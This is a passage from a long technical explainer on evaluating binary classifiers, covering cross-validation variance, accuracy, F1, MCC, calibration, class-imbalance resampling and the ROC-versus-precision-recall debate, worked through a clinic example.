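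Kohavi rejected the main alternative of the time, the .632 bootstrap. It trains on n cases drawn with replacement from the n available, which leaves about 37% of them for testing. The estimate is a weighted average of the accuracy on these left-over cases (weight 0.632) and on the training data (weight 0.368). If the labels are random and the algorithm memorises its training set, the estimate is 0.632 × 50% + 0.368 × 100% = 68.4%, although the true accuracy is 50%. On the vehicle data, the estimate for C4.5 was off by 9.8%. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) later reported that a revised version, the .632+ rule, substantially outperformed cross-validation in 24 simulation experiments, so Kohavi's results did not settle which method is better.

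In *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, Martin and Hirschberg (1996) also concluded that cross-validation with ten or more folds seemed the best approach. Riddle (1998) taught Kohavi's result in university course notes. Resampling relies on smooth learning curves, but Kohavi found an exception in the vehicle data, where the accuracy of naive Bayes fell by more than 4% as he gave it more cases.

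### Do more folds make the score less stable?

Many textbooks and tutorials present the choice of k as a trade-off in which more folds reduce bias but raise variance. In their tutorial, Baygin and colleagues still write that leave-one-out can have high variance because its predictions are strongly coupled. Any two of its training sets are the same except for one case in each, so the classifiers are nearly identical and averaging them seems to achieve little.

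O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, argue that this reasoning is misleading. They derive an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation score, valid at any sample size as long as every split trains on the same number of cases. Each patient affects the score in two ways. The patient's own test result enters the average, and the patient's record also helps to shape the classifiers that predict everyone else. Each patient i therefore has two weights: v_i, the patient's share of all the test predictions, and w_i, the patient's share of all the training. Each set of weights adds up to 1. In simplified notation, the formula is

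variance = a × Σv_i² + b × Σw_i² + 2c × Σv_i w_i + joint effects

Here a measures how much patients differ in their own test results, b how much they differ in their effect on the classifiers' performance, and c how much these two influences vary together. The joint effects come from combinations of two or more patients. The first three terms make up the first-order variance, which in k-fold cross-validation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For many algorithms the joint effects shrink faster, so they matter less as the data set grows.

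For a given training size, splitting the data differently changes only the weights, and the first-order variance is lowest when the weights are equal. With four patients, weights of 1/4 each give Σv_i² = 0.25, while weights of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 give 0.5. K-fold cross-validation tests every patient once and trains on every patient equally often, so all its weights are 1/n and no other design with the same training size has a smaller first-order variance.

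The weights are also the same for every k. With more folds, each patient appears in more training sets, but there are also more training sets, so the patient's share of the training stays at 1/n. Overlapping training sets make the test results correlated, but O'Connell and Speiser show that these correlations add up to the same first-order amount whether k is 2 or 200. The number of folds can still matter because it changes the size of the training sets, for example if the researcher sets a penalty to suit the full data set and doesn't adjust it for smaller training sets.

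Kohavi had proved a simpler version of this. If removing a fold never changes the algorithm's predictions, the variance of the estimated accuracy is accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n for any k. O'Connell and Speiser's result also covers algorithms whose predictions do change.

O'Connell and Speiser also argue that leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance of any k-fold design, because the data can be divided into single cases in only one way, so the division adds no randomness. This holds if the joint effects are well behaved and a larger training set does not make the score more variable. They regard these conditions as normal but give examples in which the conditions fail. They checked the theory on simulated data sets of 250 to 1,000 cases with one algorithm, a smoother that predicts from a weighted average of nearby cases. With 250 cases, the variance of the squared error and of the Brier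 score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. Removing one case changes a smoother little but can change a decision tree substantially, which may be why Kohavi found high variance when using leave-one-out with C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm. Under the theory, overlap between training sets is not a general reason to avoid large k, but a researcher using an unstable algorithm still has reason to prefer ten folds.

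### Repeating the division

A ten-fold score depends partly on the random assignment of patients to folds. There are about 10^27 ways to choose 20 test patients, too many for the clinic to average over. It could instead use repeated k-fold cross-validation, which reshuffles the patients and reruns the whole procedure, or repeated random splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, which draws each test set independently of the others.

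Random splitting lets the researcher choose any number of splits, but it tests some patients more often than others. If the clinic drew ten random test sets of 20 patients, about 35% of all patients would never appear in one, while others would appear two or three times. In O'Connell and Speiser's formula, Σv_i² is 1/n for ordinary ten-fold cross-validation and 1.9/n for these ten random splits. If the effects of training are small, random splitting therefore has almost twice the variance for the same number of fits. The excess variance falls to about 4.5% with 200 splits.

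For repeated k-fold, O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance into two parts:

variance = sampling variance + (split noise)/R

R is the number of repetitions. Split noise is the variation from assigning patients to folds, and sampling variance is the variation from having these 200 patients instead of another 200. Repetition reduces only the split noise. For an algorithm with small joint effects, a single k-fold pass already has little split noise, so further passes improve the estimate little.

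Eve and colleagues are more enthusiastic about repetition. They measure its benefit by the "sample gain". A gain of 5 means that the averaged score is as precise as a single hold-out test with the same amount of training data and a test set five times as large. To estimate how well each fitted model really performed, they took small samples from very large data sets and used most of the remaining cases as a benchmark. Their simulated task was to predict a number from five measurements, with 1,000 training cases and 100,000 benchmark cases. The real tasks were classifying the PatchCamelyon images and predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews with three language models. Each split held out 20% of the small sample.

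If all the classifiers made the same error on any given case, the gain after K random splits would be about K/(1 + 0.2(K − 1)). This levels off at 5, the most that could be gained by testing on the whole sample instead of a fifth of it. In the simulations, the gains for ridge regression (a linear model with shrunken coefficients) and ExtraTrees (an average of 200 randomised decision trees) stayed close to this curve. The gains for a small neural network and a regression on randomly generated features were well above it.

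| Random splits | Same errors every time | Ridge regression | ExtraTrees | Neural network | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 10 | 15 |

The neural network and the random-features method gained more because they return a different classifier each time they are trained, and these classifiers misclassify different cases. Averaging over many splits cancels some of this variation. Retraining on one fixed split helps much less. With 100 training cases, 20 fits on one split gave the random-features method a gain of 2.3, compared with 9.3 for 20 fits on new splits. Ridge regression gained nothing from refitting on the same split because it returned the same classifier every time.

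On the real data, gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. These figures are rougher because most are based on only 50 repetitions, and a check in the study suggests that estimates from so few repetitions tend to be 3% to 14% too high. Gains were smaller when data were very scarce, at only 2.2 to 4.0 after 20 splits in simulations with five to ten training cases.

### How far the two papers agree

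The gain of 15 does not contradict the claim that k-fold is already close to optimal, because the two papers compare different things. Eve and colleagues start from a single hold-out test on a fifth of the sample, while O'Connell and Speiser compare cross-validation designs with one another. A complete five-fold pass tests every case once, so for a stable algorithm like ridge regression it should reach a gain of about 5 after five fits. Random splitting reaches only 2.8 after five fits and needs around 200 to get close to 5. Much of the apparent benefit of repetition therefore comes from testing on all the data, which ordinary k-fold does in a single pass.

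Eve and colleagues found some evidence for this on the PatchCamelyon images. For one network, DenseNet121, the gain after five fits was 6.3 with five-fold cross-validation and 3.5 with random splits. After 20 fits, the two methods were too close to tell apart for any of the networks.

The papers also measure different variances. Eve and colleagues subtract each classifier's benchmark performance from its test score, so their measure leaves out the variation that arises because some training sets produce better classifiers than others. O'Connell and Speiser include that variation, and in their simulations refitting accounted for 45% of the first-order variance of the Brier score. A sample gain of 15 therefore does not mean that the clinic's estimate of its algorithm's performance has a fifteenth of the total variance. However, O'Connell and Speiser's theory holds an algorithm's internal randomness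 fixed or averages it out, whereas two of Eve and colleagues' simulated algorithms draw new random numbers for every fit, so the theory does not cover some of the benefit that these algorithms get from repetition.

According to both papers, repetition reduces the noise from splitting but cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Eve and colleagues advise researchers with spare computing time to "split repeatedly", whereas O'Connell and Speiser conclude that, under their conditions, 100 fits are better used for one run with 100 folds than for ten runs with ten folds each. Eve and colleagues did not test that alternative, because they kept the test share at 20% in all their main experiments. It would also be awkward for the clinic, where 20 ill patients are too few for each of the 100 two-patient folds to contain one.

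The argument for more folds also fails for the AUC, which compares ill patients with healthy ones. The clinic has 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. If it calculates the AUC within each fold and averages the results, it uses only 2 × 18 = 36 pairs per fold with ten stratified folds, or 360 in total. With five folds it uses 720. More folds give larger training sets but fewer pairs, and in O'Connell and Speiser's simulations five folds gave a less variable AUC than ten at every sample size. One remedy is paired k-fold, which divides the ill and the healthy separately and holds out every combination of one ill fold and one healthy fold. This uses all 3,600 pairs but requires fitting the classifier 100 times when k = 10.

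A researcher can decide when to stop repeating the splits by using a statistic that Eve and colleagues call the redundancy. Calculated after three to five random splits, it measures how similar the classifiers' errors are on cases that more than one split held out. If the errors are nearly the same each time, further splits will add little. The statistic requires a separate loss for each case, so it works for accuracy and the Brier score but not for the AUC. With a simple algorithm and 200 patients, the clinic can skip this step and run stratified ten-fold cross-validation ten times in a few minutes. This would give 2,000 test predictions, but they would still come from 200 patients, only 20 of whom are ill.

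## What does accuracy reveal about a classifier, and what does it hide?

The clinic's ten-fold cross-validation found 24 errors among 200 patients, an estimated accuracy of 88%. With TP and TN for the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and N for the number of cases,

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

Accuracy is also an average of the true positive rate (TPR) and the specificity, or true negative rate (TNR), weighted by how common each class is:

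accuracy = TPR × prevalence + TNR × (1 − prevalence)

For the clinic, accuracy is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.88. Healthy patients make up 90% of the patients, so accuracy mostly shows how well the classifier does on them.

Accuracy is the right measure when both kinds of error are about equally harmful and each class is as common in the test data as in the population where people will use the classifier. Telling two species of iris apart comes close to meeting these conditions. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that when both kinds of error are equally harmful, ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by the total harm from their mistakes. They think these conditions are rare in practice. In criminal sentencing, for example, accuracy gives the same weight to a wrongful imprisonment as to a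 wrongful release. Yet when they used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-class classifiers at two of the conferences.

### High accuracy without finding a single case

Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease. A rule that answers "negative" for everyone is right 990 times, so it is 99% accurate, but it finds no cases. A test that finds nine of the ten cases and raises 50 false alarms is only 94.9% accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the useless rule over the test.

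Trained classifiers can behave the same way. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated data in which 1% of people had the outcome, and fitted logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the median true positive rate was 0%, because almost nobody's predicted probability reached 0.5. The measurements were still informative, since the true risks had an AUC of about 0.75.

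Accuracy describes a classifier at only one threshold. The same team also fitted a model to real data to predict whether a woman's ovarian tumour was malignant from her age and two features of the tumour. The test set had 674 women, 140 of them with malignant tumours. At a threshold of 0.5, the model detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, changed these figures to roughly 72% and 76%. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 75%, below the 79% from calling every tumour benign, even though the model now detected more than twice as many cancers.

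### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Three common alternatives use the same four counts, with FP and FN for false positives and false negatives:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient. The table gives all of these measures for the two examples. The ovarian figures are approximate because they come from rounded rates and, for the lower threshold, from the middle of the ranges that van den Goorbergh and colleagues report.

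| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% prevalence: always "negative" | 99% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% prevalence: finds 9 of 10, 50 false alarms | 94.9% | 92.5% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Ovarian tumours: always "benign" | 79% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ovarian tumours: model, threshold 0.5 | 82% | 63% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Ovarian tumours: model, threshold 0.192 | 75% | 74% | 0.55 | 0.41 |

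Balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, however small the class is. At 1% prevalence, one missed case therefore lowers it as much as 99 false alarms. Whether that weighting is suitable depends on the disease.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low. It is high when a classifier finds most positive cases with few false alarms. It ignores true negatives, so it changes if the researcher swaps the positive and negative classes. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) imagine a classifier tested on 91 ill and 9 healthy people. It identifies 90 of the ill people correctly but labels all the healthy people ill too. F1 is 0.95 and accuracy is 90%, while MCC is −0.03. With "healthy" as the positive class, F1 would be zero.

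MCC is the correlation between the true and the predicted labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high only if the classifier does well on both classes and most of its positive and most of its negative predictions are right. The screening test in the table scores just 0.36 because only 9 of the 59 people it flags are ill. The formula becomes 0/0 for a rule that always gives the same answer. Chicco and Jurman set the value to 0 in that case, the limit as one replaces the empty cells with ever smaller numbers.

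### How the costs of errors determine the threshold

If a patient has probability p of being ill, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving them unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose that missing a malignant tumour is four times as bad as referring a woman to a cancer surgeon unnecessarily. The best threshold is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, close to the lower of the two thresholds in the ovarian study. If each missed malignant tumour counts as four unnecessary referrals, the model's mistakes on the 674 women add up to about 97 × 4 + 21 = 409 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 39 × 4 + 128 = 284 at 0.192. Calling every tumour benign would total 560. The lower threshold is therefore much better, even though it is less accurate.

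Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which corresponds to a risk threshold of 0.5. Doctors who find it hard to say how much worse one error is than the other can consider the threshold itself. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain that treating everyone with a risk above 0.1 means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

### What accuracy leaves out about probabilities

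The cost rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients who get a prediction of 0.2 should turn out to be ill. Accuracy can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, because it treats all predictions on the same side of the threshold as the same.

Suppose two classifiers divide 200 patients into the same two groups of 100, with 80 ill patients in the first group and 20 in the second. Classifier A assigns patients in these groups probabilities of illness of 0.8 and 0.2, and classifier B assigns 0.99 and 0.01. At a threshold of 0.5, both are right about 160 patients. They also rank the patients identically, so their AUC is the same.

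| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (0.8 and 0.2) | 80% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B (0.99 and 0.01) | 80% | 0.196 | 0.93 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of illness and the outcome, with ill counted as 1 and healthy as 0. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the true outcome. Lower is better for both. Log loss penalises B more heavily because it grows without limit as a classifier becomes more certain of a wrong prediction.

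The difference between A and B matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is a predicted probability of 0.05. A user of classifier A would flag all 200 patients, while a user of B would send home the second group, including its 20 ill patients.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

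q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p = q. The term q(1 − q) is unavoidable, so a Brier score needs a baseline. At 1% prevalence, telling everyone that their risk is 1% scores 0.0099, which looks excellent. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated too, although they can't distinguish one person from another.

Flores and colleagues explain that if users set their thresholds by the cost rule, the Brier score is proportional to the average cost of mistakes over all possible cost ratios. Log loss is a similar average with more weight on extreme ratios. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that such an average includes ratios no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%. This seems a sensible compromise for a clinic that knows only roughly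 how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

### Should the Matthews coefficient be the default?

Chicco and Jurman argue that researchers in every field should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1. Their example with real data uses gene activity in colon tissue from 62 people, 40 of whom had cancer. Over ten random splits of the data, the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies each person by the most similar cases in the training set, had the highest average accuracy (80%) and F1 (0.87), but it correctly classified only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had the highest average MCC (0.55) and correctly classified 85% of the people with cancer and 69% of the healthy people.

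The example shows that the choice of measure can change which classifier ranks first, but it doesn't show that the ranking by MCC is the right one. Nearest neighbours found 92% of the cancers, so a doctor who mainly wants to avoid missing one might still prefer it. The ranking is also uncertain because each test set had only about 12 people. Chicco and Jurman later recommended MCC over the AUC too, in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023).

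One objection is that MCC depends on prevalence. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the relation themselves. With φ for prevalence and β for the share of cases that the classifier flags,

MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) × √[φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β))]

A classifier that gets 70% of each class right has an MCC of 0.4 on balanced data. One that gets 80% of each class right has an MCC of only 0.3 if 5% of the cases are positive. The authors therefore accept that MCC is unsuitable for comparing results from different data sets, and recommend sensitivity + specificity − 1 instead. They still defend using MCC within one data set because, of the measures they examined, only a high MCC guarantees that sensitivity, specificity, precision and the reliability of negative predictions are all high.

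*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticises the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for favouring classifiers whose predictions are more skewed toward one class. On balanced data, a classifier that gets 45% of the positives and 95% of the negatives right has the same accuracy, 70%, as one that gets 70% of each right. The first classifier has a higher MCC, 0.46 compared with 0.40, only because it labels fewer cases positive. The paper recommends expected cost instead.

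*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann, 2024) describes a more serious problem with using MCC to handle class imbalance. As positives become rarer, the classifier with the best possible MCC finds a very small share of them, and in some cases that share falls towards zero. F1 has the same problem. Holzmann proposes modified versions of both metrics with an extra setting that limits this effect.

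MCC and F1 can also be higher for a model with wrong probabilities than for one with the right ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares the true model with ten others. At a threshold of 0.5, the true model had an MCC of 0.308 and an F1 of 0.437, while one of the others had an MCC of 0.336 and an F1 of 0.561. None of the ten had a higher accuracy than the true model at that threshold.

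Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated errors in the reference labels and found that a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high MCC. But these errors also distorted recall, precision, F1 and the other measures in the study, so they are a reason to check the labels whichever measure one uses.

MCC's reputation also comes partly from repetition. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) traces the often repeated statement that it is "generally regarded as a balanced measure" to a 2007 Wikipedia edit with no evidence behind it. Unlike accuracy, MCC does expose classifiers that ignore one class. But using it by default means accepting a trade-off between types of error that nobody has chosen. A researcher who can say even roughly how serious each type of error is will learn more by weighting the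 errors accordingly.

### Does balancing the training data help?

Many researchers respond to class imbalance by changing the training data. Random undersampling discards majority cases until the classes are equal, and random oversampling duplicates minority cases. SMOTE creates artificial minority cases, each at a random point on the line between a real minority case and one of its nearest minority neighbours. Researchers should apply these methods only to the training part of each split.

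Classifiers trained on balanced data usually find more of the rare class at a threshold of 0.5. Much of this gain comes from balancing raising the predicted probabilities of that class. The clinic's data has nine healthy patients for each ill one, so balancing it multiplies the odds of disease by nine. For a patient whose real risk is 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, a predicted risk of 50%. A threshold of 0.5 after balancing therefore flags roughly the same patients as a threshold of 0.1 before it.

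The results of van den Goorbergh and colleagues fit this explanation closely. They measured the calibration intercept, which is zero when predicted risks are right on average and negative when they are too high. The ovarian training data had 2,177 benign and 518 malignant tumours, so a shift in the odds alone would give an intercept of −ln(2,177/518) = −1.44. The models trained on balanced data had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. Their AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80, and lowering the original model's threshold gave similar sensitivity and specificity. If doctors had used the balanced models to refer everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, the harm from unnecessary referrals would have outweighed the benefit.

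Dividing the odds by the same factor can undo the shift, and Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues give a correction of this kind in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. But if the shift has to be undone, there is little reason to balance the data unless balancing also improves the ranking of patients. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.122 without SMOTE and 0.180 with it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model lowered its score to 0.123.

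Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to eight types of model and ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, oversampling left the AUC of one model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.038. Undersampling a very large set of intensive-care records produced the only clear gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, but raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

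*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best evidence for resampling, a 2019 benchmark by Kovács that tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets with four learning algorithms. SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, and that of support vector machines, which separate the classes by the widest possible margin, from 0.857 to 0.900. For these algorithms, resampling does more than move the threshold, because a shift in the odds alone would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

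Intharah and colleagues included the strongest algorithms for tabular data and compared resampling with a tuned threshold, neither of which the benchmark did. In their experiments, SMOTE did better than no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the geometric mean of TPR and TNR, which depends on the threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUC. With random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no detectable difference to AUC, and tuning the threshold without resampling gave a better geometric mean than SMOTE did.

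For a clinic that wants risk estimates, the evidence favours training on the original data and choosing the threshold by how serious each type of error is, though this evidence is weaker for samples as small as 200 patients. Andersen and colleagues tested only resampling to equal class sizes and warn that their results may not apply to extremely small, highly imbalanced data sets. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a protocol for a review of studies from 2009 to 2024, includes a plan to test whether the effect of resampling depends on sample size. Undersampling looks especially unpromising for the clinic, since it would shrink each training set in ten-fold cross-validation from 180 patients to 36.

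## What does the area under the ROC curve reveal, and does it mislead on imbalanced data?

Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient measure a classifier's performance at a single threshold. A clinic that has not yet decided how many false alarms it can accept may want to compare classifiers across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. The AUC is the area under this curve.

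### From scores to a curve

Suppose a classifier gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy patients scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, it flags nobody, so the true positive and false positive rates are both zero. Lowering the threshold flags one more patient at a time. Each ill patient moves the curve up by 1/3, and each healthy patient moves it right by 1/4.

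| Threshold just below | Newly flagged patient | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ill | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | healthy | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | ill | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | ill | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | healthy | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | healthy | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | healthy | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and a height of 1 over the rest, so

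AUC = (1/4 × 1/3) + (3/4 × 1) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

The area under the curve is also the share of ill–healthy pairs in which the classifier gives the ill patient the higher score. Each step to the right represents one healthy patient, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of ill patients with a higher score. One ill patient outscores the healthy patient at 0.7, and all three ill patients outscore each of the other three healthy patients, so 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 of the 12 pairs are correct. If an ill and a healthy patient have the same score, the curve takes a diagonal step and the pair counts as half.

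The AUC is also the average true positive rate when every false positive rate from 0 to 1 counts equally. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, says that part of the AUC's appeal is objectivity. The user has no settings to choose, so two researchers with the same data get the same number.

### What the area leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier halved every score in the example, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a clinic using a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody. A high AUC therefore does not show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated, where to put the threshold, or how much harm the mistakes will do.

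The AUC also includes parts of the curve that nobody would use. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated two classifiers that illustrate the problem. Classifier C gives few healthy people high scores, while classifier D gives few ill people low scores. Both have an AUC of 0.80, but at a false positive rate of 10%, C finds 56% of ill people and D finds 34%. At a false positive rate of 50%, C finds 84% and D finds 94%.

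One remedy is the partial AUC, which measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate. Richardson and colleagues stop at 10% and rescale the result so that guessing still scores 0.5. On this scale C scores about 0.71 and D about 0.57. They also compared two ways of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. A leading program had an AUC of 0.89, and a simple rule based on how often each position binds had 0.87. The gap widened from 0.02 to 0.07 when they measured the area only up to a 10% false positive rate, the range that matters to a scientist choosing which positions to alter.

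ROC curves often cross, as those of C and D do. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets in which only one data set had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

### Does AUC use different costs for different classifiers?

Hand's main objection would apply even if the curves never crossed. He imagines a user who will set the threshold to minimise the total cost of errors but does not yet know the costs. This user could list the plausible cost ratios, find the smallest achievable loss at each, and average these losses, giving more weight to the more plausible ratios. Hand proved that, for one particular set of weights, the result depends only on the AUC and the prevalence φ:

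average smallest loss = 2φ(1 − φ)(1 − AUC)

These weights are a problem because they come from the classifier's own scores. For a calibrated classifier, a threshold of 0.18 is best when a missed case is 0.82/0.18 ≈ 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of all patients have a predicted risk of 0.18, that 4.6-to-1 ratio gets half the weight.

Suppose two calibrated classifiers each sort the clinic's 200 patients into a higher-risk and a lower-risk group. In the last two rows of the table, each false alarm counts as 1 and each classifier uses its best threshold.

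| | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 100 patients, 18 ill | 20 patients, 11 ill |
| Lower-risk group | 100 patients, 2 ill | 180 patients, 9 ill |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Cost ratios behind the AUC, with their weights | 4.6 (50%) and 49 (50%) | 0.8 (10%) and 19 (90%) |
| Loss if a missed case counts as 4 | 80 | 45 |
| Loss if a missed case counts as 19 | 120 | 180 |

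F has the higher AUC, but E is the better choice if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Any single summary of crossing curves can mislead in this way. Hand's further point is that the figures of 0.72 and 0.75 are averages over different cost ratios, although the harm of missing a case does not depend on which classifier missed it. He likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. (Whether a gap of 0.03 could be chance is a separate question, which researchers often examine with DeLong's test.)

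Hand proposed replacing the AUC with the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, it gives most weight to equal costs and less to extreme ratios, but he recommends that researchers who know more about the costs also use their own weights. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) revisited the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*.

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that Hand's criticism doesn't affect the AUC as a measure of ranking. The AUC is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, which means the same thing for every classifier. They also argue that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Real users may never have seen the ROC curve, and the best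 threshold on one data set may not be best on the next.

They instead consider a user who picks a random patient and uses that patient's score as the threshold. The relative cost of the two errors varies independently of the threshold, with every value of one error's share of the combined cost equally likely. The expected loss is then

2φ(1 − φ)(1 − AUC) + [φ² + (1 − φ)²]/2

The distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. The second term is the loss added by choosing thresholds badly. With classes of equal size, even a classifier with a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4. Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variation on the area under the cost curve, an existing measure, and that the H measure's default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

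Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, restate the objection without mentioning costs. They calculate the average share of correct classifications when the threshold follows the distribution of the classifier's scores:

[φ² + (1 − φ)²]/2 + 2φ(1 − φ) × AUC

This equals one minus the expected loss in the reply by Flach and colleagues, so the two sides agree on the algebra. They disagree about whether taking the threshold from a random patient treats all classifiers alike. Flach and colleagues think it does, because every patient is equally likely to supply the threshold. Hand and Anagnostopoulos object that the resulting thresholds, expressed as probabilities, differ between classifiers. They argue that it would be irrational to expect to use a threshold of 0.9 with logistic regression but not with a random forest.

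They do accept that the AUC is coherent when a user will flag a fixed share of people, for example because a screening programme can afford only so many follow-up examinations. The threshold then has to differ between classifiers. But even then, using the AUC means treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which they think is rarely, if ever, appropriate.

If the clinic plans to set its threshold by the costs of errors, neither account describes it well, because Flach and colleagues' imaginary user ignores costs when choosing a threshold and Hand's cost weights change with the classifier. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give the more practical advice to choose thresholds using what is known about the conditions of use, then compare the classifiers' expected losses. This suggests basing the clinic's final choice on a cost-weighted count of errors, or on a Brier score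 computed over plausible thresholds. The AUC is still useful for checking how well a classifier ranks patients.

### Why precision can collapse while AUC stays the same

A separate dispute is whether the area under the ROC curve misleads when one class is rare. Suppose a clinic tests 10,000 people with a classifier that has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

| Prevalence | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Precision |
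|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.08 |

The ROC curve is the same in all three rows because each of its rates uses people from only one class. But at 1% prevalence, eleven of every twelve flagged people are healthy.

A precision-recall curve shows this drop by plotting precision against recall (the true positive rate) as the threshold falls. Researchers often summarise the curve by average precision, the mean of the precision values at the scores of the positive cases. For the seven patients at the start of this section, these values are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. If there were ten healthy patients at each of the four healthy scores, the values would be 1, 2/12 and 3/13, and their average would fall to 0.47, while the AUC would still be 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and an average precision roughly equal to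 the prevalence.

### The case for precision-recall curves

Davis and Goadrich argued in 2006 that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic view of an algorithm when one class is much larger than the other. A large increase in false positives may barely change the false positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 people are ill, 99 more false positives raise the rate by only one percentage point. But if the classifier finds 90 of the ill people, going from 99 false positives to 198 lowers precision from 48% to 31%.

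*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) supported the claim in its title by simulating five kinds of classifier, from random to perfect. Richardson and colleagues later used the score distributions of two of these for C and D. These distributions imply the following areas.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
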